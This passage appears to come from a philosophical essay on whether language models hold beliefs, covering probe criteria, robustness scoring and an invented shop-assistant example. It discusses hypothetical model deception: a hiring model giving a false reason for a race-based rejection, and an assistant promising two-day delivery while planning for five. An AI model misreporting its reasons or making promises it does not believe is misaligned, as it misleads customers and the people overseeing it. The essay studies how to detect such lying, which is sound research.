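Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also discuss an experiment that bears on rewording. People told to pick out the spades and clubs from a deck are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the extra negations in the second group's representation of the task. If they are right, a model that answers "Is it false that goldfish can remember things for months?"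 poorly may still have the belief and only have trouble with the form of the question.

Their own criteria for belief would probably exclude language models. Shevlin points out that they expect beliefs to grow stronger over time when left alone, and evidence against a belief to feel unpleasant. He compares this to defining vision by the light-sensitive cells of vertebrates, which would be useful for studying vertebrates but would imply that insects, whose cells work differently, can't see. Schwitzgebel, defending dispositions, similarly argues that a general account of belief should not depend on details of how human minds happen to work. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he adds that representationalists treat a cartoon sketch of the mind as if it were real.

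The dispute remains open. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's claim that in-between cases favor dispositions over representations. Language models may qualify as believers more easily under other representational theories than under Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models meet key conditions of several of these theories.

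Herrmann and Levinstein look for representations too, but for practical reasons. People reveal their beliefs by betting, for example, whereas a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a representation of truth inside a model to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the representation is mostly correct on subjects the model should know about.
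- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent and don't change when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation to decide what to write.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, not truth itself.

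Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper on a rainy day. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein don't demand a sharp line between believers and nonbelievers, because a representation can meet each of their criteria to a greater or lesser degree. But if nothing inside a model comes close to meeting the criteria, they think it would not be very useful to say that the model has beliefs, however robust its answers were. They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time or during a conversation, and most robustness tests measure this kind of stability.

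A practical weakness of their approach is that a probe can be unreliable. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods for reading beliefs from a model's internals are too fragile for this purpose and that researchers should ground them in behavior. Researchers can use each kind of evidence to check the other. When a probe and a model's behavior agree, there is more reason to trust both. Disagreements, like those found in models playing historical figures, are worth investigating.

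### Whether a model lied

Even someone who prefers profiles will sometimes need a verdict, for example to decide whether a model lied. To lie is, roughly, to assert something one believes to be false in order to mislead, so that decision requires taking a position on what the model believed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists deception among several concepts that depend on belief, and notes that there is still no universally accepted theory of belief.

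Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a company that lets a language model interview job candidates, recommend whom to hire and explain its choices. If the model rejects a candidate because of her race but cites her lack of experience, the company needs to know whether the explanation was honest. The company can't tell from a list of scores whether to keep using the model.

A yes-or-no verdict can rest on a graded measure. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure from a continuous reading, and they can move the cutoff if treatment becomes safer. Someone investigating a model could demand more evidence before calling a false statement a lie than before correcting it. Shevlin points out that legal institutions often set working criteria for concepts that philosophers still dispute. He suggests that it is appropriate to speak of deceit when a model shows a stable pattern across contexts, but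 not after a single odd reply.

Whether a model is lying depends on what it believes when it makes the statement. Suppose a model normally affirms a claim under almost any wording, but a user's argument has just persuaded it that the claim is false. If it then denies the claim to the user, it may be sincere, even though it would appear to be lying if judged by its usual scores. An investigator would need to reproduce the conversation up to that point and test what the model took to be true there, for instance by giving it a task that depends on the answer.

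### Objections to scoring robustness

If developers trained a model to repeat a slogan under every wording and against every argument, the slogan could score very high and look like an unshakable belief. The natural remedy is to test whether the model can use the claim, since a model that has learned only a sentence shouldn't be able to apply it. Slocum and colleagues' model trained only on paraphrases had this difficulty applying what it learned.

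A fixed persona is harder to detect, because a model can stay in character while it writes code or gives advice. Shevlin observes that role-play usually implies a performer whose own beliefs and intentions explain what the character does. Researchers can look for situations where a performer would drop the part, such as when a wrong answer would cause real harm. If the model never drops it, a strict behaviorist would have to say that the model believes what the persona says, but a representationalist would still want to examine its internal representations. Schwitzgebel notes that a strict behaviorist would also attribute beliefs to an object made of solid balsa wood, if it could somehow always act like a believer.

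A good believer gives way to good evidence, so a high score for resistance may be a fault. Researchers can deal with this by scoring sound and unsound arguments separately and subtracting:

discrimination = (share of unsound arguments resisted) − (share of sound arguments resisted)

A model that resists every argument scores 0, and so does one that gives in to every argument. A model that resists 90% of the unsound arguments and 30% of the sound ones scores 0.6.

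This measure is still crude, because a sound argument shouldn't always change the answer. On the standard Bayesian view, which Herrmann and Levinstein cite as the model of good belief change in people, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, and then reads a report that is ten times as likely if the claim is false. The odds should fall to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 0.66, so the model should keep its answer but become much less sure. A second, independent report of the same strength should lower the probability to 0.16 and reverse the answer.

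Researchers can score a model this way only if they know how strong the evidence is. They can control this for invented facts about a town or a chemical. But people disagree about which arguments are sound on string theory or the morality of euthanasia, so scores on those topics would partly reflect the researchers' own opinions.

Robustness also differs from degree of confidence, as it did for Ruth and Omar. A person who has tossed a coin thousands of times may be certain that it lands heads half the time, and nothing will change their mind. Their probability of 0.5 for the next toss is very robust, but they don't believe that the coin will land heads. Conversely, Geraldine is confident in each situation, but her answer is not robust. A robustness score therefore can't replace the verdict by itself. It has to be reported with the answer that is robust and the probability the model gives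 that answer.

The last difficulty is that the measures are only weakly related, much as the predictors of attitude strength are in people, so they may not put a model's beliefs in a single order. One claim clearly ranks above another if it scores higher on every measure. If *k* measures are completely unrelated, the chance that this happens for a given pair of claims, in one direction or the other, is

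2 × (1/2)*ᵏ*

If the measures were independent, one claim would rank above the other on all three measures in a quarter of pairs, and on all five in one pair in sixteen. Real measures are probably positively correlated, which would raise these figures. For the remaining pairs, the order depends on how much weight a researcher gives each measure. Schwitzgebel would accept this, because he holds that the dispositions that matter most vary with the reason for asking, so there may be no answer to which of two claims a model believes more. The dependence on weights is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to rank models on a public leaderboard.

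### Three claims and a threshold

An imaginary online shop has trained its assistant, a language model, to tell customers that all parcels arrive within two days. But when the assistant helps someone order a birthday present, it usually allows five days for delivery. Researchers test this claim and two others, using 20 paraphrases, 20 unsound arguments and 20 practical tasks for each. The invented figures below are the shares of paraphrases where the assistant affirms the claim, arguments where it keeps to it, and tasks where it acts on it.

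| Claim | Rewording | Argument | Use in action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Goldfish can remember things for months | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| All our parcels arrive within two days | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

A yes-or-no verdict on the claim about water loses almost no information, because anyone who hears that the assistant believes the claim can guess that all three scores are high. The same would be true of a claim with three low scores.

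The other two claims have the same average, so any threshold on the average gives them the same verdict. The assistant counts as believing both at a cutoff of 0.7 and neither at 0.8. Yet it will give good advice about an aquarium but back down when a customer objects, while it will defend the delivery promise to anyone and then ignore it. Someone who relied on the verdict would be wrong about one of them.

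A threshold on a single score works better when the purpose is clear. If the shop wants to know which claims the assistant will act on, a cutoff of 0.8 on the use score correctly separates the water and goldfish claims from the parcels claim. If it wants to know which answers the assistant will keep when a customer argues, the same cutoff on the argument score separates water and parcels from goldfish. A separate yes-or-no verdict on each of the three scores allows eight possible patterns, which is enough to tell these claims apart, but it still treats a score of 0.79 like one of 0.10.

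Researchers who replaced the verdict would report only the first three scores for each claim. Those who supplemented it might say that the assistant believes the claim about goldfish but gives it up easily under argument. Those who used the scores as conditions might require each to be at least 0.8 before attributing a belief. Only the claim about water would then qualify. The other two would remain undecided, since failing the conditions doesn't show that the assistant disbelieves a claim.

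Twenty trials are too few to set a firm cutoff, because a score of 0.85 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.97. But the gaps between scores of 0.40 and 0.90 on argument, and between 0.30 and 0.85 on use, are large enough to trust.

The parcels also raise the question of lying. A threshold of 0.7 on the average implies that the assistant believes its promise and so is being honest with customers. The low score for use suggests that it doesn't believe it, because the assistant plans as if delivery takes longer than it says. People can show this kind of mismatch without being insincere. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but act as though they thought otherwise. The assistant might likewise have learned the promise from the shop and the realistic delivery times from ordinary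 text without ever connecting the two, as Lewis failed to do with Nassau Street. Researchers could test this by putting the promise and the five-day plan into one conversation and asking the assistant which is right. If it says five days but still promises two to the next customer in the same conversation, it will be much harder to call the promise an honest mistake.
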